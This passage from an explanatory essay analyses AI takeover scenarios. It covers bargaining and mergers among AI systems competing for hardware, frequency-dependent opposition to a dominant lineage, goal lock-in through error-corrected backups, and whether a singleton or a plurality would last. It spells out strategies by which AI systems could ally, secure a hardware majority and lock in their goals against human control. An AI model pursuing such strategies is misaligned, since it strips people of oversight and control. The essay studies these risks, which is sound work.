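| Nobody | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| All three rivals | 60%, 40% |
| The leader and one rival | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Two rivals | 40%, 40%, 20% |

The ability to merge therefore helps whichever side combines first. The leader has the easier task because it needs only one partner, while the rivals all have to agree. If each of the three rivals independently had an 80% chance of staying in an alliance against the leader, all three would stay only 51% of the time.

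In 1954 the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of bargaining power that shows the leader's advantage. A system's power is the chance that it brings a group above half of the total hardware when the four systems join one at a time in random order. The leader does so if it joins second or third, so it has 50% of the bargaining power with 40% of the hardware. Each rival has about 17% of the power.

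No agreement between the systems is safe while any of them can still switch sides. Suppose the leader's three rivals, B, C and D, ally and plan to take a third of control each. If the leader offers B 40%, B accepts. C, which now gets nothing, can offer to join the leader for 30%, so the leader drops B. But C would prefer a third to 30%, and B and D would prefer a third to nothing, so the three rivals ally again. Ordinary alliances could keep shifting like this indefinitely. A completed merger ends the switching because the original parties no longer exist separately and can't accept a better offer.

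The leader needs its first partner badly, so it should offer good terms. Once it has 60%, it no longer needs the others, and later partners have little to bargain with. Each rival can foresee this and may hurry to be first, even if all three would prefer to stay independent.

Members of human alliances have also been tempted to make separate deals. Several of the coalitions against revolutionary France and Napoleon collapsed when members made peace on their own. In March 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia promised at Chaumont not to make peace separately, and Napoleon abdicated the next month. AI systems that could verify such promises, perhaps through inspectors from each side, might form such an alliance much sooner.

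The leader also has to persuade a partner to give up its independence. A rival that can't check the successor's goals may prefer an alliance of equals, in which it keeps its own hardware. Millidge expects a growing group to need goals that appeal to many possible members. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs cooperate and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A leader with a narrow goal could still attract partners by giving their goals some weight, but each added partner would leave less weight for its own goal.

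The example treats AI systems as the owners of the computing power, but at present companies own or rent it, and governments can block mergers between those companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A US government that took control of all the AI hardware on its territory would therefore have a majority without any merger between AI systems. But a majority might not be enough to win. If defending a data centre is much easier than capturing one, a system with 60% of the computing power might be unable to defeat even a rival with 20%.

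### Success attracts specialised opponents

Competition can limit a leader even if its rivals never ally. In frequency-dependent selection, how well a variant does depends on how common it is. A successful species becomes a large target for predators, parasites and competitors, and those that specialise in exploiting it spread. This shrinks its advantage, while species with different weaknesses do better. Millidge points to plankton, which compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain extremely diverse. He regards the process as a gradual version of rivals allying against whoever is winning.

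The same could happen to a lineage of AI models. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a weakness in a model, and exploiting it brings in $100 for each instance attacked. The attack would lose $900,000 if the model ran as 1,000 instances, but make a profit of $3 million if it ran as 40,000. Attackers would therefore study the large lineage and leave the small one alone. Competing developers would likewise have more reason to design products that were good at what the leading model did badly.

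Whether the extra attention stops a takeover depends on how much it slows the leader's growth. Suppose a lineage starts with a growth advantage of 5% per step, but loses 0.1 percentage points of that advantage for each 1% of the world's hardware it runs on. At 10% of the hardware its advantage is 4%, and at 50% the advantage is zero, so its share stops growing there. If better defences reduce the loss to 0.04 points, the lineage still has an advantage of 1% when it runs on all the hardware, so the extra attention doesn't stop it from taking over.

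Specialised opponents also need time and hardware. A lineage that starts with 1% of the hardware and doubles its share every month can control all of it in less than seven months, perhaps before anyone has developed an effective counter. Once it does, outside opponents have no hardware to run on, and the only remaining opponents are inside the lineage, such as copies that put their own reproduction first.

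### Whether the winner lasts

A takeover might still be temporary, since dictators die and their successors may have other plans. People who study the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean a state of the world that is very likely to persist for an extremely long time. *What is lock in* collects definitions of the term, including one by the physicist Jess Riedel. If an AI singleton's values don't change over time, those values are locked in.

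Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. In their scenario, most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AI systems and give it the means to defend itself.

The argument depends on several abilities that human institutions lack. AI systems don't have to die, so there is no succession to fight over. The institution can keep exact copies of the systems it started with, not just a written constitution that later generations might reinterpret. If it suspects that its current systems have drifted, it can run the originals again and ask for their judgement. It can also spread its backups widely, so a disaster in one place wouldn't destroy its goals.

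Error correction protects the stored goals from gradual damage. Suppose the institution stores each binary digit of a file in three places, and each copy has an independent one in 1,000 chance of changing between checks. At each check, the software restores the value that at least two of the three copies share. The restored value is wrong only if two or more copies have changed, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, the restored value is wrong about once in 100 million.

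This preserves the file but doesn't guarantee that a system will keep applying it the same way. In the Palladium article *God Hates Singletons*, editor-at-large Wolf Tivy argues that no value system can stay the same while it transforms the world, because the transformation undermines the assumptions behind those values. His example is American liberty, which was a fairly clear idea in the eighteenth century but has since become ambiguous, partly because of its own success. An AI system told to protect every person would have a similar difficulty once people could be copied, because it would be unclear from the instruction whether deleting one of ten identical copies kills someone.

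The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could ask its original systems the question. If it restored them to the same state and gave them the same evidence each time, they would usually give the same answer. That answer might be arbitrary, but the institution could apply it consistently throughout its existence. So Tivy's argument is better evidence that a singleton would end up pursuing something its creators never intended than that it would lose power.

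He also argues that a singleton would have trouble staying united. A government needs armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities, and each develops its own interests even when all of them agree on ultimate values. According to Palladium, an outside enemy can force such factions to cooperate, but a singleton has none, so its factions would compete for control and sometimes go to war. For example, a system's data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States might eventually fight each other.

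Human history supports this, but human officials want promotions, money and safety for themselves. If both data centres ran copies that cared only about the same outcome in the world, neither group of copies would gain by defeating the other, though they could still disagree about facts or lose contact. Nobody has shown that developers can give AI systems such impersonal goals, or that the goals would survive if the copies specialised in different jobs for a long time.

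Tivy also cites mathematical results on the limits of self-reference, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem, as a sign that perfectly rational unity is impossible. These results limit what a system can prove about itself, but a system doesn't need a complete proof of its own reliability to stay in power, just as a bank can operate for centuries without one. Löb's theorem also allows two FairBots to prove that they will cooperate with each other.

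How long a takeover lasts matters less than either side suggests. If a singleton has a 1% chance per century of falling apart, it lasts 10,000 years on average. To last a million years on average, it would have to reduce that chance to 0.01%. The difference would hardly matter to people who had lost control to it. Its collapse wouldn't necessarily help them either, since power would probably pass to its warring parts.

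### One system, a coalition or many

A takeover by one system is most likely if its developer keeps the weights private, its copies share the same goals, and each gain in ability brings a larger advantage than the last. Copying then turns a better model into a large workforce before rivals can respond. Backups help the winner keep its goals, and its control of the hardware prevents defeated rivals from returning.

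The outcome for humans would depend almost entirely on what the winner wanted. Shulman points out that a group of copies could provide a uniform army, police force and civil service, with perhaps one copy to watch each resident. The group could use these to enforce a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. A singleton would raise the risk that someone imposes objectionable values on the world, but lower the risks from unrestrained competition.

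A coalition can take over even if no member could do so alone. The ability to merge goals makes this more likely if the weaker systems combine first. Joint inspection can have the same effect for systems that want to remain separate. A coalition's goals would be a compromise, so a single developer's mistake might do less damage. Millidge suggests that if most AI systems have decent and overlapping values, they will have a strong incentive to unite against one that lacks them.

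But a coalition has to satisfy only the parties it needs. In the example with four competitors, humans who controlled one of the 20% shares would have the same bargaining power as any other rival of that size. They could insist that the successor give weight to human interests, provided they could verify that it would. If they had handed that hardware over to AI systems, they would depend on some coalition member caring about them.

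Lasting plurality, in which no system or group gains final control, is more likely if many independent owners have both backups and the hardware to run them. Public weights help because anyone can copy them. Distillation and the merging of related models also help weaker developers keep up. Specialised opponents would prevent any lineage from growing too large, as long as the harm they do to it rises quickly enough as its share grows.

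People could benefit from having several competing systems by playing them off against each other, but they wouldn't necessarily be safe. Shulman expected intense competition to push lineages into modifying themselves in ways that raised productivity but risked insanity or a change of values. Any lineage that refused could fall behind and lose its hardware. In space, the colonists that spread fastest might be those that spent nearly all their resources on spreading and left almost nothing for worthwhile lives. He thought emulations would try to form a singleton to prevent this, and would have to do so before they dispersed too widely to coordinate.

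Tivy thinks plurality is the only stable outcome, but in Palladium he predicts that AI with general human abilities, if it works, will eventually cause human extinction even without a singleton. He recommends slowing the growth of computing power to give the world more time to adapt, and continuing to make AI systems more careful and easier to correct. Shulman proposed selecting and training benevolent emulations from among the earliest ones, before competition shaped their descendants.
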